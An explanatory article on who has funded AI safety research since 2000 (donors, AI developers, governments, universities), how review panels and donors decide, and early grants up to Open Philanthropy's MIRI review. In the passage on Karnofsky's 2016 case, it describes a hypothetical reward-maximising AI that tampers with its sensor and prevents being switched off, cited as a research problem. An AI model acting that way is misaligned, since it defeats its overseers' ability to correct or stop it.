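# Philanthropic funding of early AI safety research, and the trade-offs of taking money from AI developers

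## What AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, such as work on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and policy research. For roughly two decades from 2000, a few private donors paid for most of it, while universities, government science agencies and the established foundations that follow academic priorities paid for little. Money now also comes from AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are awkward funders because they have the chips, the unreleased models and many of the best-qualified people, but also sell the products whose dangers the researchers are looking for.

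People disagree about what counts as AI safety research, which affects every estimate of its funding. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, separate AI safety from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals mainly with bias, transparency and power. The two overlap on privacy, manipulation and many other topics, but safety researchers give far more weight to catastrophes, including human extinction. Counting work on fairness as safety research gives a much larger total than counting only work on extreme risks.

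### What the money buys

AI safety funding mostly pays for people's time. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) compares wages with total expenses in the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for theoretical work, spent $1.60 in total for every dollar of wages. Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models, spent $3.30. Computing costs probably explain much of the difference, since experimenters have to pay for time on the specialised chips that run the models.

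Computing and salary costs are both rising. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking describes urging grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. Redwood alone is to get more than $70 million over two years.

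Access to models is harder to buy. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but researchers need the developer's consent to test a model before release or to study internal workings that the developer keeps private. Even governments need this consent. DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, lists access agreements with the major developers among the achievements of its AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

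### Four kinds of payer

A government agency can hire researchers itself or fund others through a published call, in which officials name a topic, applicants send proposals and reviewers rank them. Britain's AI Security Institute does both. It has more than 100 technical staff and runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 for work on areas critical to national security (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). A government agency expects the researchers it funds to stay on the topic, account for their spending and produce results that officials can use.

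Universities pay less visibly, through professors' salaries and places for doctoral students, and they largely let researchers choose their own questions. They decide whom to support mainly at hiring and promotion, when other academics judge a candidate's publications. In return, they expect researchers to teach, publish papers and, in most technical subjects, win outside grants. A university laboratory may therefore cost the university rather little. Most of the academic safety groups listed in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* appeared to rely on money from donors such as Open Philanthropy.

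Private donors need almost no one else's approval to make a grant. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Such donors get no product or profit from a grant. They want progress on the problem as they understand it, and if the results disappoint them, they usually respond by not renewing the grant.

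AI developers spend their safety research money mainly on their own employees. Managers decide what those employees work on and expect the work to make the company's models both safer and fit to sell. Developers can also fund outside research, either by making grants directly or by paying into a pooled fund, where a separate body allocates money from several contributors. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million that the AI Security Institute created. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would not influence which projects the fund selects. An older pool, the AI Safety Fund, drew more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Its managers chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals,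 according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A developer that pays into a pooled fund can expect useful findings, which its competitors can also read, and some credit with the public and regulators.

### Grants, credits and conflicts of interest

Recipients can spend a general support grant as they choose, but must spend a restricted grant on a stated purpose. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in general support. A month earlier it had given the company Conjecture $457,000 for one training programme in London. An organisation with general support can drop a failing project and start another immediately, but under a restricted grant it has to ask the funder first.

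The labels can be misleading. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records a 2026 grant of $150,000 for a single programme, a series of meetings between leading scientists, but labels it "core support", which sounds unrestricted.

In-kind support is help other than money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing that it values at $250 million over five years. Because the giver sets the price, the stated value can be well above what the gift costs to provide. Recipients cannot pay wages with in-kind support, so it works like a tightly restricted grant and suits people who already have salaries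 but need computing power.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not it does, though people often hear the phrase as an accusation. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, while he and Tuna were also paying for research and advocacy meant to influence companies like it. The couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly, as Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents*, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". By that November it was worth an estimated $500 million. The conflict existed whether or not the shares had changed any grant. A safety researcher employed by a developer also has a conflict of interest, as does an outside tester who hopes for the next contract.

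### The first donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who provided the money. They aimed to build a friendly, self-improving AI, and the institute turned to the danger such an AI might pose only around 2005. The investor Peter Thiel became its lead donor. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the key funders of the field up to 2012. It gives no amount for the Atkinses' first gifts, but the scale was modest, and in 2011 the institute's offices were still four apartments in Berkeley.

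Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave AI safety research a university base from 2005. (Campos and Schiff date its founding to 2003.) Its remit covered anything, including AI, that might end or permanently cripple human civilisation.

Eight-figure funding arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then about a year old, which distributed the money to researchers through an open competition. Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million, which was how Open Philanthropy entered the field, and in 2016 it made AI safety one of its focus areas. Thiel seems to have stopped giving at about the same time. Tuna and Moskovitz, like many of the smaller donors who followed, came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

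The field was still tiny in 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending at about $9 million. That estimate cannot include much of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted that year to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017. By 2022 it was spending about $73 million a year on AI safety. The FTX Future Fund, which was funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, added perhaps $32 million between February and August 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt in November. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 across technical safety, security and the training of new researchers. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

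### Current spending by type of payer

Good figures exist for some donors and a few government bodies. For other funders there are only estimates, some close to guesses. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* tries to break down spending across the whole field for 2025, but its figure for all philanthropy, $150–250 million, is too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a better source for donors. It is an ongoing survey of private funders, run by a platform that makes such grants itself. The table uses Manifund's figures for donors and the EA Crux Project's for the rest.

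| Payer | Estimate for 2025 | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers (internal work) | $400–700 million | Safety teams inside the companies, including some work on making models follow instructions |
| Private donors | $510–570 million | Mostly grants and commitments by the larger funders |
| Government agencies | $100–200 million | Standards, model testing and some military work |
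| Universities | $50–100 million | Theory, robustness and fairness |

These lines add up to roughly $1.1–1.6 billion. Some money may be counted twice, because funders also fund one another. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

The figures for donors are the most reliable. The upper figure is the sum of Manifund's entries, and the lower one uses Coefficient Giving's own total instead of Manifund's somewhat broader count of Coefficient Giving's grants. Both leave out donors who do not publish their giving, as well as a few who do, such as the Future of Life Institute with about $7 million. Manifund also keeps a database of individual grants, and it uses its own best guesses for funders that report nothing.

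Manifund's entries for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much, but this total is not the amount spent that year.

Coefficient Giving's billion dollars consists of commitments, some of which cover several years. For example, its $68 million for the research group Epoch AI is meant to last three years. Longview Philanthropy's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

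The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants it includes. Counting this money under private donors is also debatable, because the foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026 according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 the foundation gave away about $7.6 million for all purposes.

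The British government department DSIT plans to cut the AI Security Institute's funding slightly, from £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the following four years.

Estimates of how much universities contribute depend almost entirely on what counts as AI safety research. In 2023 *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put academia's own contribution at about $1 million a year, counting only research into extreme risks that effective altruist donors had not paid for. The model behind that figure gave a range from $220,000 to $64 million. The EA Crux Project's figure of $50–100 million includes work on fairness, which the stricter count excludes.

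AI developers' own safety staff may account for the largest share of safety spending, but outsiders know least about them. Manifund's survey omits them. Headcounts of the field have had the same problem. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* objected that it included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers' safety spending is hard to measure partly because the same work can serve both safety and sales. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful ones and also makes it a better product. The EA Crux Project counts such training as safety spending, and excluding it would give a smaller figure.

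The 2023 overview's method can be used to check the EA Crux Project's estimate of $400–700 million. It multiplies the number of safety staff by a typical salary and doubles the result to cover benefits, offices and computing, which comes to about $600,000 a person at OpenAI and Anthropic. For four companies in 2023, this gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, the 2023 method gives $180 million, less than half the low end of the EA Crux Project's range. Higher pay since 2023 would close some of the gap, and heavy use of computing could close the rest, since a safety team inside a developer can run experiments that no nonprofit could afford. But the EA Crux Project's estimate is still the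 weakest number in the table, and whether developers or private donors were the field's biggest funders in 2025 depends on it.

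## Why universities and governments funded so little of it

Governments and foundations funded AI research long before companies invested heavily in it, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes their grants as a steady source of support in the field's quieter years. Some established foundations also funded work on AI's harms. By 2017 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had raised $26 million from the Knight and Hewlett foundations, among others. Total spending on AI safety research that year was perhaps $9 million. Mainstream funders therefore had money for AI, and some had money for its ethics, but very little reached research on extreme risks. This was partly because of how science agencies choose between proposals and partly because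 of what AI academics believed about the risk.

### How a science agency chooses

Suppose a computer scientist in 2009 wants to study whether a program that rewrites its own code would keep the goals its designers gave it. None of a science agency's calls for proposals mentions self-modifying programs, so the scientist applies to its general AI programme. An official there picks reviewers, mostly academics who work on something close to the proposal. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) puts a typical one-off panel at five to seven specialists, though standing committees can have 30 to 50 members. The reviewers score each proposal, the panel ranks them, and the agency works down the list until the money runs out. At the time of that paper, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for medical research, was funding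 fewer than one application in six, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) about one in four.

Suppose five reviewers score an AI safety proposal out of 10. Two give it a 9 because they think the question is important and hardly studied. Two give it a 3 because the applicant has no data and no accepted way of measuring success. The last gives it a 2 because nobody has built a self-rewriting program worth worrying about. The average is 5.2, below the cut-off of 7. A rival proposal with four 7s and an 8 averages 7.2 and gets the money, although none of its reviewers was especially excited about it.

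Averaging reviewers' scores penalises any proposal that divides opinion. To reach an average of 7, this one needed a total of 17 points from its three sceptics, who gave it 8. It would still have failed if one sceptic had given it a 9, since three 9s and two 3s average only 6.6. Suppose 40 percent of qualified reviewers would give the proposal a 9 and the rest would give it a 3. A panel of five would pass it only if at least four members were enthusiasts, which would happen about 9 percent of the time if the panel were drawn at random. If only a fifth of reviewers were enthusiasts, the chance would fall below 1 percent. A private donor who trusts one of the enthusiasts can fund the proposal without a panel's approval.

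The rule has a sensible purpose, since the three low scores may be right, and an agency that funded whatever two reviewers out of five loved would waste a lot of public money. Some agencies also let officials use their own judgement. At the NSF the panel only advises, and officials can fund a lower-ranked proposal if they think the panel has missed something. But an official who does this has to defend the choice, which is easier when the applicant works in a recognised field.

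### What early AI safety research lacked

In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute, Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, writes that academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record, a definite target and a home in some discipline. He says the institute began with none of these.

The research had no discipline of its own, which made it harder to fund. The question about self-modifying programs belongs partly to computer science, mathematical logic and philosophy, so a panel from any one of these fields could fairly say that it belonged to another. MIRI's research agenda also drew much more on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine-learning work did, so a machine-learning panel would have found it unfamiliar as well as speculative.

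Applicants' track records were just as much of a problem. Campos and Schiff point out that early funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence, because the subject had no curriculum, university programmes or credentials. Researchers shared much of their work on internet forums without formal peer review, so an academic reviewer who looked up an applicant's publications might have found a series of blog posts. Only a minority of the staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research.

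The field also lacked agreed methods. Researchers could not experiment on the systems that worried them, because those systems did not exist, so they argued from general principles. Public funders often want preliminary results before they will pay for a full project. Even in medicine, universities give small "seed" grants so that researchers can gather enough data to apply to the NIH. An AI safety researcher in 2009 had no obvious way to produce such data.

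AI safety research was also associated with science fiction, and the researchers did little to discourage the association. MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and many of the people around it and the Oxford institute were transhumanists, who favour using technology to change human beings radically.

Academic grants could also pull researchers away from AI safety. The Oxford institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. Its staff did the contracted work and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. Sandberg recalls that with only three salaried researchers besides the director, the institute sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The institute was productive by ordinary academic standards, publishing 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but it didn't hire its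 first technical AI safety researchers until 2011 and 2012.

### Evidence that reviewers penalise novelty

Scientists often complain that review panels punish new ideas. Boudreau and colleagues tested this in a real grant competition for research on endocrine diseases at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators worked alone and rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Applicants and evaluators did not know one another's identities.

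To measure novelty, a professional librarian tagged every proposal with the standard subject terms used to index medical papers. The team then calculated what share of the possible pairs of terms in each proposal had never appeared together in the published literature. Proposals with a high share counted as highly novel.

After controlling for the topic, the applicant's publications and features such as length, the most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. That is about one standard deviation of all the scores, and enough to turn an 8 into a 5.3. The estimate uses a smaller set of 689 scores, for proposals from within the university. The penalty fell almost entirely on the most novel fifth of proposals, while at the lower end a little more novelty raised the score. A proposal on self-modifying AI would surely have been in the most novel fifth.

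Reviewers with the most expertise in a proposal's subject, judged by their own publications, scored it roughly a point lower than those with the least, probably because they could see more of its faults. Reviewers also disagreed so much that differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on who read the proposal.

The experiment is limited as evidence about AI safety because it concerned medicine and its evaluators never met to discuss the proposals, as a panel would. The team also could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average, which would make the low scores partly correct. They did show that self-interest did not appear to explain the scores. They think reviewers misjudge unconventional ideas by interpreting them with knowledge developed for other problems.

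*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, backs people rather than projects, commits to them for years at a time and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are shorter, require researchers to set out their aims in advance, and are hard to renew if the project fails. The study tracked changes over time in the output of HHMI scientists and of NIH-funded winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the second group to resemble the first. HHMI support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by an estimated 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also moved further into new subjects.

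The scientists were not randomly assigned to funders, and HHMI may have spotted promise that prizes and past publications do not capture. The study also covers only scientists who were already stars. It supports the view that patient funding encourages exploration, but it provides little evidence about giving such funding to unknown researchers in a field without standards, which is what funding AI safety would have meant in the 2000s.

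### What AI academics thought of the risk

Reviewers who think a problem isn't real may give proposals low scores even without a bias against novelty, and in 2009 most leading AI researchers seem to have held roughly that view. The best record of their views is a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. People like these, or their students, sat on review panels.

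After months of discussion, the AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. Separate subgroups covered long-term fears, near-term problems such as privacy and malicious software, and law and ethics. Horvitz and Selman's (2009) interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describes overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about humans losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup on long-term fears treated them largely as the concerns of lay people, futurists and novelists. It wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

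The interim report gives few of the panel's reasons for its doubts. The chairs contrasted AI with the biology of 1975, when researchers had just learned to modify genes and had halted some experiments, but progress in AI had been gradual, and AI scientists openly called it somewhat disappointing.

Still, the panel's members agreed on the value of more work on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, so as to avoid unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. This fairly describes part of today's AI safety research. A funder who read the report in 2009 could have issued a small call for proposals on those topics.

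In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel had felt no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Within about five years, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributes this mainly to machines starting to see and hear, after more than 50 years of trying, which meant that decades of work on planning and reasoning could at last connect to the real world. Much of this progress came from neural networks, which many researchers had earlier abandoned and whose success surprised the field. Even so, Selman saw no consensus on what to do about the risk.

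Many eminent people remained unconvinced by worries about AI. Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written to explain Open Philanthropy's growing interest, Karnofsky (2016) allowed that Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but found no systematic argument that they were that far off. A survey of leading researchers by Bostrom and Vincent Müller suggested shorter timescales. Its median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that by 2024 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky did not trust the survey much, since people had probably answered off the cuff and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

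Even funders who accepted the danger had a respectable argument for waiting. Open Philanthropy conceded in its 2015 overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Researchers nearer the time would understand the problem better and might make the early work redundant. Open Philanthropy went ahead because the risk might arrive sooner and a research field takes years to build. An agency with good proposals on present-day problems to fund could reasonably have decided to wait.

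### Conservatism, weak research or reasonable doubt?

Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety proposals that public agencies rejected before 2015, and there may have been very few. Without such a count, the timing of events is the best guide to why mainstream funders stayed away.

Reasonable doubt and thin research seem enough to explain why universities and governments funded so little AI safety work in the 2000s. The people best qualified to judge thought the danger was remote, and those who disagreed had published little that a computer scientist could check. Even an open-minded panel might well have rejected most of their proposals. This explanation is partly circular, since researchers without money produce less research, but agencies weren't obliged to fund them before they had produced more.

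A preference for working outside academia also mattered, though more for some researchers than for others. MIRI set itself up outside the universities from the start. The Oxford institute's researchers did apply for academic grants, but complained that a shortage of unrestricted private money forced them to.

These explanations weaken after about 2014. By then a good fraction of AI researchers took the risk seriously, and in 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a grant competition with $10 million from Elon Musk. It drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. Many of the applicants may have had no interest in extreme risks, since the topics included self-driving cars, liability law and unemployment. But the topics also included how to prove that a system meets its specification and how people can keep control of a running system. Academics were plainly willing to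 propose such work once someone put out a call for it.

The NSF issued its own call eight years later, in 2023. Other public money for related topics arrived earlier, including programmes from the American military research agency DARPA on explainable AI and on assuring the safety of autonomous machines. Those programmes count as AI safety research only on a broad definition. If they are excluded, the delay between 2015 and 2023 is hard to attribute to a lack of willing researchers, and institutional conservatism must explain much of it. Agencies build programmes around existing research communities, and this one was still forming, largely with private money.

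### University centres and the end of the Oxford institute

Private donors could avoid review panels by giving to a university. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the first three years of the Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn helped to found a centre for existential risk at Cambridge. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) explains that Stanford's long-running study of AI and society grew out of the Asilomar panel. Horvitz and his wife paid for the study themselves. In 2016 Open Philanthropy helped to fund a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

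Donors can fund researchers at a university, but the university still controls their contracts, hiring and whether they can accept more money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, in its closing statement. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

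Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the grievances that the institute and the university had with each other. The institute's staff calculated that getting one small grant into their account had taken 308 emails, and jokingly called that amount of effort "the Oxford". During the pandemic, a donor offered to fund an expansion of their Covid forecasting, partly to hire outside software engineers, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the underlying problem was that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world.

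The faculty also had grounds for complaint. The institute had grown larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that being uncooperative constantly hurt the institute. Staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty with bills. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the institute's programme for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

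Then in January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended and investigated him, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that it closed the institute because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it, and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how best to structure its research.

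Outsiders cannot tell how far the stated reason was the real one. The freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, so the scandal cannot have started the conflict, though it is unlikely to have helped. Lack of money does not explain the closure either. Donors wanted to give, and the largest, Open Philanthropy, asked the vice-chancellor to grant the institute more autonomy, a request that was apparently poorly received. The affair is better evidence of how universities host research than of how they fund it. It also helps explain why researchers who could raise money privately often preferred an independent nonprofit.

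### Public money since 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made advanced AI a political subject, and public funding followed within months. The NSF's $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, funded research on making systems that learn from data dependably safe. The NSF kept its usual process of a call followed by expert review, but limiting the call to safety removed one of the main obstacles, because reviewers no longer had to decide whether AI safety deserved money more than computer vision or robotics did. They only had to choose the best safety proposals.

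Governments also set up their own institutes. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, whose budget is now £60 million a year. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for an American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the following year. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

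Ministers and legislators made these decisions without needing an academic panel to agree. A politician persuaded by a few experts can act much as a private donor does, but with far more money. The 2025/26 budget of Britain's institute alone exceeded Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending in 2022.

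## How private donors chose what to fund

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's grants needed approval from only two people, Cari Tuna and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that a donor with this freedom should take risks that other funders cannot. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

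### Betting on hits

The argument starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value was also 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000). A donor who cares only about expected value would have no reason to prefer the safe grant, and would choose the risky one if success would prevent 6,000 deaths instead of 5,000.

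Karnofsky thought that this reasoning would often favour risky grants. Donors have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they are best placed to fund long shots. He also pointed out that the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and that Katharine McCormick was apparently the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He accepted that many failures may have been forgotten, but replied that he had picked these examples from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists.

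Karnofsky's rules were meant to avoid ruling out the best possible grants. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, because evidence costs money and a donor who waits for it will mostly back ideas that others have already funded. It would not defer to expert opinion, though Karnofsky would have worried if no expert agreed with him. He wanted few decision-makers, since a compromise between many people is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. He also preferred to fund a strong leader with few conditions rather than pay an unremarkable organisation to carry out the donor's plan.

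Karnofsky was unusually relaxed about conflicts of interest. He shared a house with people who had similar interests, and some of his staff had closer ties to possible grantees than he did. He argued that if he asked friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose the people whose opinions he valued most and perhaps one of the few grants that really mattered. Instead, staff would tell decision-makers about their ties to possible grantees and look hard for opposing views. He accepted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and badly informed, and that there was a real risk they were right.

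### The 2016 case for AI safety

Open Philanthropy compared causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little money and effort a problem already receives) and tractability (how much good further work could do). In 2016 it made AI a major priority, and Karnofsky wrote the case for doing so under these three headings.

AI's importance came mostly from the possibility of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance of its arriving within 20 years was at least 10 percent, and much more confident that it was at least 1 percent. Such AI might cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident.

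Karnofsky thought the extreme risks of AI were neglected because only a few organisations worked on them, although AI research as a whole had plenty of money. Musk, the largest donor until then, had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

His main doubt had long been tractability, since early research might be obsolete by the time it mattered. He changed his mind partly because researchers could now name problems to work on immediately. One involves systems that learn by maximising a reward signal. A system trained this way on Atari games plays well because its reward is the score. A far more capable system acting in the real world might get the maximum reward by tampering with its own sensor and preventing anyone from switching it off. Tests might not reveal this behaviour, since it might appear only once the system was sophisticated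 enough. Funding the research would also increase the number of people who understood the subject, even if the research itself led nowhere.

Karnofsky didn't multiply these judgements into a single number, but a rough calculation shows how much the result depends on guesses that nobody in 2016 had the evidence to settle. If transformative AI would have a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people, and a $1 million grant would avert one such catastrophe in 100,000, then his 10 percent gives an expected benefit of 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.00001 × 8 billion, or 400 deaths prevented, which is close to the safe grant's 500. With his more cautious 1 percent, the benefit falls to 40. If the grant would also avert only one catastrophe in 10 million, it falls to 0.4.

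A serious objection to the method is that, with eight billion lives at stake, a donor can justify almost any grant by guessing a slightly larger probability. Refusing to guess doesn't solve the problem, because a donor who gives nothing to AI safety is in effect assuming that the probability is small. Judging causes by the three criteria avoids false precision but still relies on guesses.

A problem may also be neglected because sensible people have looked at it and decided against it. Karnofsky saw this danger and tried to guard against it by knowing the field well. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and got 25. Most of these researchers seemed broadly supportive but had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.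 The conversations were therefore a fairly weak check on what Karnofsky called the risk of an "echo chamber". He also listed the possibilities that well-funded AI companies would do all the useful work anyway and that catastrophic accidents would prove easy to prevent.

### The 2015 competition

The field's first big grant competition used a review panel, even though the money was private. Musk announced his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, after the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and the institute set aside $6 million of it for a first round of grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives Open Philanthropy's account of what followed.

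Applicants could request money for a research project or for a new centre on policy and forecasting. AI experts reviewed nearly 300 first-round proposals, and the institute asked the better applicants for second-round proposals. Meanwhile, an Open Philanthropy programme officer read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded. The panel met in late June to make the final choices. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended and calculated that another $1,186,000 would cover all the proposals the panel thought strongest, and Open Philanthropy contributed that amount.

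*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that the institute announced about $7 million in awards to 37 teams on 1 July. About one applicant in eight succeeded, roughly half the National Science Foundation's rate at the time. The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Among the smaller awards was $49,310 for AI Impacts, a small forecasting project. Together with a little money from Oxford, this was enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015).

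Open Philanthropy thought the panel favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. Although it tolerated risk, it said it would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had picked the winning proposals.

The panel had to distribute Musk's donation in equal parts over three years, so it could not have spent all the money if it had funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's contribution solved this problem, and many applicants agreed to extend their projects. The institute also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application less worthwhile. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped strong proposals between rounds, perhaps for this reason. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that now underlies the leading AI systems, ended up somewhat under-represented.

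GiveWell also describes a tension that affects most relationships between donors and grantees. Open Philanthropy wanted the institute to be frank about weak proposals, but the institute was also asking it for money. The institute overestimated how many first-round proposals were very strong. Many of the people involved also knew one another. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy, and five had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where an Open Philanthropy analyst involved in the funding decision had worked.

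### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are an unusually well-documented case of a donor funding research it doubted. Few outsiders were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, so Open Philanthropy set up its own review in 2016.

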